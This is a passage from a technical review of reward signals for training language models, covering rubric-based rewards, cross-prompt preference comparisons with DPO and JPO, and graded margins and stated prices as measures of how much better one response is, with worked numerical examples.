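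Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent of the variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in how often responses met each criterion. Some criteria may be easier to meet, which would raise the score on any rubric that includes them. But the criteria also apply to different kinds of conversation, so some of the variation may reflect real differences in how well the models answered.

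Physicians disagreed on the verdict in 28 percent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13 percent where nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how often they disagreed. Rubric scores are therefore probably least dependable on vague prompts such as "make it better".

These results cover only the shared criteria. In PRBench, two experts used prompt-specific criteria to grade responses to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and GPT-4.1's agreement with them was similar, at 0.61.

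### Do rubric rewards improve training?

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make better rewards than a single rating given without a rubric. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A language model wrote a rubric for each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged the Qwen model's responses. In their best variant, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations after training on about 3,500 others.

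| What the judge used for its rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Also a generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Also a generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Also the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but so did information about the right answer. When a reference answer was available, turning it into a rubric added about 4 points. The relative gain from rubrics over plain ratings was up to 31 percent on HealthBench and up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that uses no rubrics. HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on them.

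None of this shows that the scores are comparable across prompts, since GRPO removes each prompt's level and unit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that if every response in a group fails an essential criterion, rescaling within the group could by itself raise the group to full credit.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the sum of points with a model from educational testing. It assumes that

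P(response meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where z is the quality of the response, bⱼ is the difficulty of the criterion, aⱼ measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior distribution for quality. Two responses with equal points can therefore get different rewards.

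With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, this method satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than GRPO with ordinary points, averaged over four datasets. With only half the criteria judged, its result was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could account for part of the 1.7-point difference.

This model accounts for difficulty, but it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. If we multiply all the qualities and difficulties for one prompt by k, add t to them and divide each aⱼ by k, then aⱼ(z − bⱼ) stays the same. The verdicts therefore can't determine the level t or the unit k. Yazdani and colleagues fix both by assuming that quality has a mean of zero and the same spread on every prompt. This is a convention and not a measurement, as it is in the reward models that centre each pair at zero.

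### What written criteria leave out

Explicit criteria help most when the rubric's writer can list in advance what matters. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of web search, a language model judged which of two sets of results was more useful. It agreed with people on 79.3 percent of 2,000 pairs with a rubric, and on 68.7 percent without one. Removing the criteria for faults lowered agreement by 6.5 points, while weighting all criteria equally lowered it by only 0.3 points.

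How reliably people score a criterion depends on how concrete it is. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), people marking physics exams agreed closely on whether students recognised the relevant concepts, with an intraclass correlation of 0.93 (1 means perfect agreement), but the correlation was only 0.41 for the mathematical procedures. Adding up the scores can average out some of these differences. The raters in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) disagreed on many individual criteria, but their total scores were more consistent.

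But annotators can agree on every criterion and still miss what makes one response better. In Yang and colleagues' study of legal work, lawyers' pairwise choices had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order of quality, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. The researchers suggest that lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasiveness and strategic judgement, that rubric writers find hard to list. The lawyers' preference for longer answers explains part of the difference, so it is weaker evidence that rubrics miss these qualities than it appears.

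Quality checks on a rubric can easily miss such gaps. Independent experts found 93.9 percent of PRBench's criteria justified, but they reviewed the criteria one by one, which doesn't show which criteria were missing.

One remedy is to learn the criteria from people's choices. In 65.7 percent of cases, the rubric generator in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* identified the report that experts preferred, while experts agreed with each other 71.4 percent of the time. Learning from choices can recover criteria that nobody thought to write down, but it relies on comparisons between reports on the same question, which don't show how good either report is in absolute terms.

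A competent rubric writer can probably list nearly everything that matters in an answer about a drug dosage, and annotators who use the list will apply the same standard. Rhyme and line count are easy to check in a limerick, but much of its quality depends on whether it is funny.

### Calibrating rubric answers to human scores

A developer can also learn from data how rubric answers relate to people's overall scores. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) used nine fixed questions about conversations with a technical support chatbot. Eight covered topics such as citations and conciseness, and the last asked how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4. A language model gave a probability for each possible answer to each question. A small neural network then used these probabilities to predict a particular annotator's answers, with some parameters shared by all annotators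 and some specific to each.

They trained the network on 741 annotations of artificial conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. The language model's own satisfaction scores had a typical error of 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. Calibration reduced the error to 0.42, but only to 0.60 without the annotator-specific parameters, so people given the same questions still used the scale or weighed the criteria differently.

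The size of this improvement is uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. On the artificial conversations, the error fell from 0.82 for a constant guess to 0.40, which would imply a correlation of at least 0.87 between predictions and ratings. Hashemi and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.40.

Calibrated scores get their level from the human ratings, so they are comparable across prompts only if those ratings are. All the conversations in this study were about Microsoft's Azure service, so it is unclear how well calibration works across unrelated topics. Calibration is also harder with prompt-specific rubrics. The network can learn how each of the nine questions relates to satisfaction because the same questions are used for every conversation, but a criterion about one child's dosage appears only once.

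### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps less than we might expect, because they often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On the 84 graded criteria where one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, the language models gave the same answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. Taking the median verdict of several judges was never clearly better than using the most accurate one.

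Jev and the language models also scored lower on average than human raters in six of seven sets of graded tasks. In a set of essays by language learners, people put 36 percent of their scores in the top two levels, but neither Jev nor any of the language models put more than about 4 percent there. The Decider's main version was stricter than people on some kinds of task and more lenient on others, which shifts scores on some prompts relative to others even when every judge reads the same criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though they call this explanation exploratory.

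### What common criteria and anchors would add

Including some of the same criteria in every rubric could link the prompts. In Yazdani and colleagues' model, one shared criterion with the same difficulty and sharpness everywhere would determine both the level and the unit, because we could no longer change t or k for one prompt alone. A developer would want several shared criteria, since each yes-or-no verdict carries little information.

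It is a strong assumption that a criterion is equally hard to meet on every prompt. Almost every limerick meets the criterion "The response is concise", but few legal memos do. A better common criterion would refer to an outside standard, such as whether the user could act on the answer without further help or whether following it could cause serious harm.

General criteria should supplement the prompt-specific ones, because on their own they can give a weak reward. Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained on one fixed list of criteria for all prompts did worse, since the list missed what each prompt required. More carefully chosen general criteria may do better. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derived its criteria from people's choices between chatbot answers, and they improved a model's judgements by 2.6 points on mathematics and 2.1 on code. Both tests compared responses to the same prompt.

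Alternatively, a developer can use anchors, which are responses whose worth people have already judged on one scale for all prompts. One anchor per prompt fixes the level, and two also fix the unit if the rubric score rises linearly with quality. If we use the six example responses as anchors, a rubric score of s corresponds to a worth of about 10s + 0.8 on the dosage prompt, 5s + 1 on the limerick and 1.5s on the vague request. Any further response to one of these prompts then needs only a rubric score. But with only four responses per prompt, people would have to judge half of them to provide two anchors. The anchors' values also have to come from outside the rubric, either from ratings on a common scale or from comparisons across prompts.

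## Can people compare responses to different prompts?

People can compare responses to different prompts, though perhaps less consistently than responses to the same prompt. These comparisons determine how rewards for one prompt relate to rewards for another, which same-prompt comparisons cannot do. The meaning of the resulting rewards depends on the question people are asked, because "Which response better answers its own prompt?" and "Which response does its user more good?" can favour different responses.

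### How a cross-prompt comparison fixes the level

Suppose annotators compare the flat limerick, worth 4, with the better reply to "make it better", worth 1. If the rewards for each prompt include an unknown offset c(x), the Bradley-Terry model works with the difference

[4 + c(B)] − [1 + c(C)] = 3 + c(B) − c(C)

The offsets no longer cancel. Without them, the model predicts that the limerick wins 95 percent of the time. With the spurious 6 points added to C, the difference is −3 and the prediction falls to 5 percent, so ten labels would usually be enough to reject the shifted rewards. A second link, such as one between the right dose and the better limerick, joins all six responses into one graph and leaves only one constant free.

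The direction of a difference in level is easier to establish than its size. If annotators are only half as sensitive to a gap when the prompts differ, the flat limerick wins 82 percent of the time and the fitted gap is 1.5 instead of 3. A developer can check for this by also comparing the better limerick with the same reply. These annotators would produce gaps of 2 and 1.5, which puts the limericks 0.5 apart, while comparing them directly puts them 1 apart. If the loss of sensitivity is the same in both cross-prompt comparisons, doubling their gaps corrects it.

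Ranking responses across prompts also gives some information about the units of reward. If annotators place the right dose above both limericks and the dangerous dose below both, the gap between the doses must be larger than the gap between the limericks. Same-prompt choices can't establish this without an assumption about noise. But the ranking doesn't show how much larger the dosage gap is.

### What the question measures

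The invented answers below show how the wording can change the result.

| Question | Flat limerick, or the reply asking for the missing text? | Flat limerick, or the dangerous dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Which response better answers its own prompt? | The reply | The limerick |
| Which matters more to have right? | No clear answer | The dosage |
| Which response does its user more good? | The limerick | The limerick |

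The question about answering the prompt measures fit to the task. An annotator might judge fit by how far a response falls short of the best possible one. If V(x) is the worth of the best possible response to x, the annotator is then judging

r(x,y) − V(x)

This is the true reward with an offset of −V(x). If the better response to each of our prompts is also the best possible, the values are 0 and −10 on A, 0 and −1 on B, and 0 and −1 on C. The gap between the two responses to each prompt is correct, so the careful policy still scores higher than the polished one. But the best responses to all three prompts are tied, and no number of further comparisons would separate them. Selecting the three highest-scoring responses gives an average worth of 4.7, compared with 5.7 when selecting by true worth.

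*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction for agents that act over several steps. In one example, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward so far, but the second did as well as it could from a bad start. Judging by total reward and judging by shortfall give the same choice probabilities if both sequences start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so we can't tell from same-prompt data which standard annotators used.

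In a simple grid world, the shortfall model predicted people's choices better than total reward did. Annotators given a vague cross-prompt question may therefore tend to judge fit. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a developer treats such judgements as if they were based on reward.

Asking people which answer matters more to get right measures stakes. They would choose the dosage prompt whether its answer is correct or dangerous, so their choice gives a weight for the prompt, not a score for the response. A developer could combine judgements of stakes with judgements of fit. Let s(x) be the stakes of prompt x, and let f(x,y) be the fit of response y, from 0 for the worse response to 1 for the better one. The product s(x)f(x,y) is then 10 and 0 on the dosage prompt and 1 and 0 on the limerick, which restores the true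 gain from the worse response to the better one on each prompt. The levels are still wrong, since the flat limerick and the dangerous dose both score 0. To get both the levels and the gains right, the developer needs to ask something closer to the question about the user's good.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two paths in a grid world, and tried to make them judge either total reward or shortfall. Showing people the relevant number next to each path, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their choices significantly towards the intended standard. Changing only the question's wording also moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some standards in some settings. Both paths in a pair started in the same place, so this is only indirect evidence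 about comparing responses to different prompts. It suggests giving annotators worked examples and practice as well as a carefully worded question.

Even training may not carry over to new tasks. In one study, people learned a standard in one grid world and then judged paths in another. Training on total reward still affected their judgements, but training on shortfall did not. The researchers suspect that people were tired from calculating shortfall, which is harder.

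### Are cross-prompt labels more accurate?

Sun and colleagues argue that annotators should make fewer mistakes when comparing randomly paired responses to different prompts. Two responses that one language model gives to the same prompt are often close in quality. Some prompts get better answers than others, so responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which makes the better one easier to identify.

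The theorem assumes that the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and that these distributions differ between prompts only in centre and spread. It also assumes that the probability of a correct label depends only on the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards, and rises with that gap at a decreasing rate. Under these assumptions, cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt labels.

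The first step of the proof is that moving the centres of two distributions apart can only make large gaps more common. The second is that, if the spreads are σ₁ and σ₂, a cross-prompt gap has a variance of σ₁² + σ₂², which is at least (σ₁ + σ₂)²/2. This lower figure bounds the average accuracy of the two same-prompt comparisons. The proof also assumes that the difference between two draws has a distribution of the same shape as a single draw, which is true of normal distributions but not of every distribution the theorem covers.

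To see the size of the effect, suppose that rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 within each prompt, that the prompts' average rewards also have variance 1, and that an annotator labels a reward gap of Δ correctly with probability σ(Δ).

| Pair | Variance of the reward gap | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 1 + 1 = 2 | 72.5% |
| Different prompts | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 77.8% |

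Sun and colleagues give a lower figure of 67.5 percent for the same-prompt case. That is the accuracy when the gap has a variance of 1, but as they state in their appendix, the difference between two independent draws, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 2.

The advantage depends on how much quality varies between prompts. In this example, half the variance is between prompts. If that share were 26 percent, as in HelpSteer's ratings, cross-prompt accuracy would be about 75 percent. If it were about zero, as in HelpSteer2's, there would be almost no advantage.

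A more doubtful assumption is that annotators can see a gap of a given size as easily between responses to different prompts as between responses to the same prompt. In the example, the advantage disappears if annotators' sensitivity to a gap falls by 29 percent when they compare across prompts. An annotator comparing an answer about dosage with a limerick may well lose that much sensitivity.

### A reward model as the annotator

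Sun and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model supplied the "true" scores, and a simulated annotator chose the higher-scoring response with probability σ(Δ). The researchers trained new reward models on 40,000 such labels and used each to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels picked responses with higher true scores than reward models trained on same-prompt labels did.

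To find out why, they varied how similar the same-prompt pairs were. For each prompt, they ranked ten responses by true score and paired either the middle two or the best and the worst. With the similar pairs, same-prompt training often produced a reward model that gave no improvement, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. With the diverse pairs, cross-prompt comparisons helped less, but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the similar pairs, so ordinary annotation may often have the same problem.

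The main limitation is that the annotator was simulated. It chose by subtracting two scores that were already on one scale, so cross-prompt comparisons were no harder for it than any others. The simulations show that a reward model can learn from such labels, but not that people can supply them. The results also don't show whether the new reward models had learned the right reward levels across prompts, because best-of-500 depends only on the order of the responses to each prompt.

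Some of the simulations replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with a classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison, without using the opponent as input. With same-prompt pairs, the right dose and the better reply to "make it better" each always beat their only opponent. If opponents were drawn from all six responses and the annotator made no errors, the right dose would win every time and the better reply to C would win two times out of five. Win rates would then rank the responses to all three prompts correctly, although they would distort the gaps between them.

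### Which pairs teach the most?

A label that is easy to get right may teach the reward model very little. Sun and colleagues' own error bound, described earlier, gets worse for very unequal pairs, which conflicts with their argument for wide gaps. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, resolve much of this conflict by calculating how much each comparison is expected to teach. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features φ, which are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. One comparison then contributes

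p(1 − p)(φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. Here p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the outcome is uncertain, and the other factor is largest when the responses have very different features.

With a single feature and a weight of 1, the difference in the feature equals the reward gap d, and the information is d²p(1 − p).

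| Reward gap d | Better response wins | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The most informative gap is about 2.4. In the accuracy example above, moving from same-prompt to cross-prompt pairs raises the average gap from about 1.1 to 1.6, so the wider gaps help. The gap between the right dose and a poor reply to "make it better" is 8, so a label comparing them would add almost no information.

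The formula also confirms that estimating the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as "the prompt is about medicine", requires cross-prompt pairs.

Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs to label, using three of the same language models, the same two datasets and a different simulated annotator. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, sampled 20,000 possible pairs, and had the annotator label between 125 and 1,000 of them. The best and most stable method, D-optimal design, chooses the batch that maximises the determinant of the total information matrix. This favours pairs whose labels are uncertain and which provide different information from one another.

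In most cases, every method learned faster from cross-prompt pairs. The method that picks the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes improved most. A likely reason is that when two responses to the same prompt have nearly equal rewards, they are often near-copies, while responses to different prompts can have equal rewards and very different features. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that all this depends on people's choices following one reward function for all prompts. They argue that this is most plausible when two prompts differ only slightly in wording.

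### How people choose between different prompts

For *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons from Mechanical Turk workers, with two workers judging each. The workers compared pairs of responses to either the same prompt or different prompts, and could call the two responses equal. The prompts were either Reddit posts to summarise or opening messages to a chatbot.

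| Material | Agreement, same prompt | Agreement, different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Dialogue | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The paper's text gives an average of 68 percent for different prompts, but the two figures in its table average 65.4 percent. If the 2,000 comparisons were split evenly between the four cases, the 7-point difference on summaries is a little more than twice its standard error, and the difference on dialogue could easily be due to chance.

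People can evidently compare responses to different prompts, but these results don't support the prediction that cross-prompt labels are more accurate. In the worked example with normally distributed rewards, two independent annotators would agree on 64 percent of same-prompt pairs and 70 percent of cross-prompt pairs, but here agreement fell or stayed about the same across prompts. The quality gaps may not have been wider across prompts, or people may have found them harder to see. Agreement fell more on summaries than on dialogue, even though the task was the same for every post, possibly because comparing summaries of different posts requires reading two posts. In Minni and colleagues' study of image captions, however, people agreed more often when comparing captions of different images, where the quality gaps were also larger.

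Annotators may also have interpreted the question differently. The form asked whether one response answered its instruction better than the other answered its own. But at the end it told annotators to choose the "preferred instruction, response pair", and someone could reasonably think this meant judging the instructions too.

Bansal and colleagues then looked at pairs of responses to different prompts where both had won, or both had lost, against another response to their own prompt. Annotators preferred one of the two in 71 percent of these cases. In one example, both responses had lost. One user had asked why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and a reply that suggested dry skin and a bath lost to one that recommended a vet. Another user had asked for chilli recipes, and a chatbot's reply that it had no cooking experience lost to one that asked what kind of chilli the user wanted. An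 annotator who compared the two losing replies chose the one about the dog because it answered the question.

When annotators compared a response that had won its earlier comparison with one that had lost, they preferred the previous loser in 19 percent of cases and called the two equal in 28 percent. Bansal and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. That may be true, but a single fixed scale would also produce many such reversals. For example, the flat limerick lost to the livelier one but is better than any reply to "make it better". Even if all prompts had the same distribution of quality and nobody made mistakes, the previous loser would be better than the previous winner in one case out of six, because both responses to its prompt would be better than both responses to the other. If quality had as much variance between prompts as within them, this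 would happen in about 27 percent of cases, which is also about the rate observed when ties are excluded.

Annotators' written explanations are better evidence that context matters. The reply about chilli lost to another reply to the same prompt because it contradicted itself, and lost to the reply about the dog because it didn't answer the question. Both criticisms are fair, but which one the annotator noticed may have depended on the reply it was compared with.

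Some responses may be too different to compare sensibly. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a request for a fried rice recipe, where the ideal response is helpful, and a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi, where the ideal response is a refusal. They suggest comparing responses only when the instructions are similar. This would make each choice easier, but a developer who compares medical prompts only with medical prompts and poems only with poems gets two sets of comparisons with nothing connecting them. A chain of gradually changing prompts could connect them, but the errors add up along the chain.

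### Training a policy on cross-prompt choices

An ordinary reward model can learn from cross-prompt labels without any change to the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO can't, because its scores leave out the term β log Z(x), which no longer cancels when the prompts differ. The reward difference is then

r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂) = β log[π(y₁|x₁)/π₀(y₁|x₁)] − β log[π(y₂|x₂)/π₀(y₂|x₂)] + β[log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)]

The better limerick and the better reply to "make it better" tied earlier, each with a DPO score of 0.38 (for β = 1 and equal reference probabilities). Their rewards differ by 4, and the whole difference comes from the missing log Z term, which is 4.62 for the limerick and 0.62 for the vague request.

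If a developer ignored that term and trained on this comparison alone, DPO would have to produce the difference of 4 by changing the policy. The limerick's score can't exceed 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 1, so the score of the better reply to C would have to fall to −3.31, a probability of 1.8 percent. The policy would then give the worse reply to "make it better" 98 percent of the time, because annotators had correctly said that the limerick was better than the better reply to C. Training on same-prompt labels as well would push that reply's probability back up, but the two sets of labels would conflict.

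Bansal and colleagues propose *joint preference optimization* (JPO), which replaces the probability of the response with the probability of the prompt and response together. The loss is

−log σ(β log[π(x_w,y_w)/π₀(x_w,y_w)] − β log[π(x_l,y_l)/π₀(x_l,y_l)])

Each JPO score is the DPO score plus β log[π(x)/π₀(x)], where π(x) is the language model's probability for the prompt text. When both responses are to the same prompt, the added term cancels and JPO becomes DPO.

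Bansal and colleagues describe the extra term as a correction for the probability of the instruction, and nothing in the loss sets it equal to β log Z(x). But it can do the same job. Suppose that the model fits cross-prompt choices perfectly, so that its score for every pair is r(x,y) − k for a single constant k. Then

π(x,y) = π₀(x,y) exp[(r(x,y) − k)/β]

Summing over all responses to x gives π(x) = π₀(x) Z(x) exp(−k/β), and therefore

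β log[π(x)/π₀(x)] = β log Z(x) − k

In this ideal case, the model stores each prompt's level in the probability it gives to the prompt's text. Its responses are the same as those of DPO's optimal policy, and its scores are comparable across prompts. A real model trained on a few thousand noisy labels may be far from this ideal.

In the experiments, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and measured how often its responses beat the reference responses in the datasets.

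| Training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, but it trained on about twice as many comparisons because it added cross-prompt labels to the same-prompt ones. In a fairer test on summaries, JPO used an equal mix of the two kinds, with the same total as DPO, and still reached 71.9 percent. With cross-prompt labels alone, it reached 71.7 percent. Cross-prompt labels were therefore at least as useful as same-prompt labels for this task, although much of the gain over DPO could come from the change of loss or from chance.

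This training used labels from GPT-3.5 rather than the human choices. GPT-3.5 also judged the results, so a policy that learned GPT-3.5's particular preferences would score well. On summaries, GPT-3.5's labels matched people's choices in 63 percent of same-prompt comparisons and 60 percent of cross-prompt ones. As in the simulations, the final evaluation compared responses to the same prompt, so it didn't test whether JPO's scores were comparable across prompts.

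In another experiment, JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test with a broader range of instructions. For this experiment, Bansal and colleagues paired a winning response to one prompt with a losing response to another and assumed that the winner was better, without collecting any cross-prompt judgements. Their own annotators, comparing summaries and dialogue, had preferred the winner in only about 52 percent of such pairs.

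## Can people say how much better one response is?

People can often tell a big improvement from a small one, and the prices they put on improvements can help a developer decide which ones to give up to get others. In one small experiment, stated prices predicted people's preferences between two models better than counting wins did. The evidence that using prices improves a fully trained language model is much weaker.

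Asking how much better one response is than another is meant to make differences in reward comparable across prompts, but not the reward levels themselves. Suppose an annotator would pay $10 to get the right dose instead of a dangerous one, and $1 to get a lively limerick instead of a flat one. A developer can then prefer a policy that gives the right dose and the flat limerick to one that gives the dangerous dose and the lively limerick, although nobody has compared a dosage answer with a limerick. But the annotator has to use the same scale on both prompts, so that "much better" or "$10" means as much for a limerick as for a dosage.

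### Grades and margins

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million comparisons for its chat models. Annotators chose the response they preferred and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta trained its reward models with the margin loss −log σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's and m is larger for stronger preferences.

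Margins can restore some of the information that choices lose. In the earlier example, untrained annotators picked the right dose only 73 percent of the time, which made its fitted gap 1, the same as the limerick's. Now suppose that all of them, including those who choose wrongly, call one dosage answer "much better" and one limerick "slightly better", and that the developer sets m to 3 and 1. The loss on the dosage is smallest where

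0.73 σ(3 − Δ) = 0.27 σ(3 + Δ)

which gives a gap of about 3.5. The same calculation for the limerick gives 1.6. The dosage now counts a little over twice as much as the limerick, which is closer to the true ratio of 10.

That ratio depends on numbers the developer made up. HelpSteer2-Preference used 1, 2 and 3 for its three grades. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the reward model INF-ORM uses 1, 3 and 10, with GPT-4o assigning the grades. Using a margin of 10 would raise the fitted dosage gap to 10.5 without changing any annotator's grade. The top grade also has no upper limit, so a gap of 4 and a gap of 10 may both be "much better". An annotator who grades limericks by the standards of limericks may also call the livelier one "much better", which gives that pair the same grade as the dosage pair.

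Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on clearly different responses. But it also pushed the scores towards two clusters, one high and one low, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. This suggests that score gaps may be a poor measure of how much better one response is, because a reward model with two clusters tends to give a pair either a small gap or a large one of roughly fixed size. *Llama 2* warns that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards.

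Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because the improvements from it shrank with scale. Annotators still graded their preferences, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest. This removes many noisy labels, but it gives every remaining pair the same weight. A pair in which one limerick is clearly better counts as much as a pair in which only one response gives the correct dose. According to Lambert, most projects go further and reduce every grade to a winner and a loser.

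*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates the strength of each preference instead of asking annotators to grade it. Using that strength as the margin improved the reward model's accuracy. According to a later paper on margins, the strength is the average gap that several reward models predict between the two responses' rewards. If those models learned only from choices, the margins can't add information about stakes that the choices lacked.

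### Are the grades reliable?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (74 percent), but in only 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (59 percent). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. The repeat comparisons measured whether people preferred the same response, not whether they gave the same grade. The researchers then tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

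*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) checked the grades in HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, against other annotators. It set aside one annotator's verdict on each pair and kept the pairs where the remaining annotators agreed on the winner. The held-out annotator picked the same winner 96.4 percent of the time when the others' preference was weak on average, and 100 percent of the time when it was moderate or strong.

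Perfect agreement on nearly 4,000 verdicts is suspicious. HelpSteer2-Preference discarded outlying preferences, as described earlier. If HelpSteer3 used a similar filter, any verdict that contradicted two "much better" verdicts would be missing from the data, and the filter alone would produce the perfect agreement. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that the grades are evenly spaced. It also doesn't show whether the gap in quality is larger or only larger relative to the noise.

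Choices alone also have this second problem, because they show only the ratio of a reward gap to the prompt's noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that margins in known reward units could separate the gap from the noise, but only if a prompt has margins that don't add up. For example, the margin might be 1 from the first response to the second and 1 from the second to the third, but 1 rather than 2 from the first to the third. Excluding responses paired with themselves, only 12 of 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts meet this condition, because almost all have a single pair of responses.

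They therefore trained a small network to estimate q(x) from the prompt, and in the DPO loss they divided the difference between the policy's gap and the margin by this estimate. They also adjusted for response length. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with another reward model as the judge.

| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
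| Fixed margins | 54.8% |
| Margins and length adjustment | 56.6% |
| Margins, length adjustment and learned q(x) | 65.3% |

Fixed margins did even less for a 1-billion-parameter model, which won 50.6 percent of the time with them. The learned scale helped more, but it isn't a measurement of noise, because it can reflect other things, including how much response length varies on a prompt. It is also limited to values between one half and 2, so it can't correct a tenfold difference in units.

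### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for prices instead of grades. The annotator picks the better response and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Unlike grades, prices have no top category, and $10 is ten times $1 on every prompt.

The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgements from five labellers, who were either undergraduates or freelancers with experience of labelling language models' answers. The prompts and responses came from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. In one example, a user asked about common data structures. One response listed several and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the labelled value of the improvement was 6.34. In another, both responses correctly explained what "nuclear family" means, and the labelled value of the more formal and informative one was only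 0.13 higher.

The labellers didn't actually pay the prices they gave. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research to argue that hypothetical payments don't differ much from real ones. But a labeller pricing a stranger's question about a child's medicine has to imagine the stakes, which is harder than pricing something for their own use. The dataset also mixes prices with judgements that express each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement worth 1. On a small separate set, the labellers' answers had a "congruence" of about 67 percent, but the paper doesn't define the term. Each training example had only one labeller, so errors in individual prices can average out only across similar examples.

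To train a policy on the prices, Whitfill and Slocum use a variant of DPO that they call CDPO. If Δ is the difference between the two DPO scores and w is the price, it minimises the average of

(Δ − w)²

Unlike in ordinary DPO, a single label therefore gives the gap a finite target.

Before training, they divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, since $10 from one labeller may mean the same as $5 from another. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But the theorem holds only if the constant is the same for all prompts, and this step uses a different one for each labeller.

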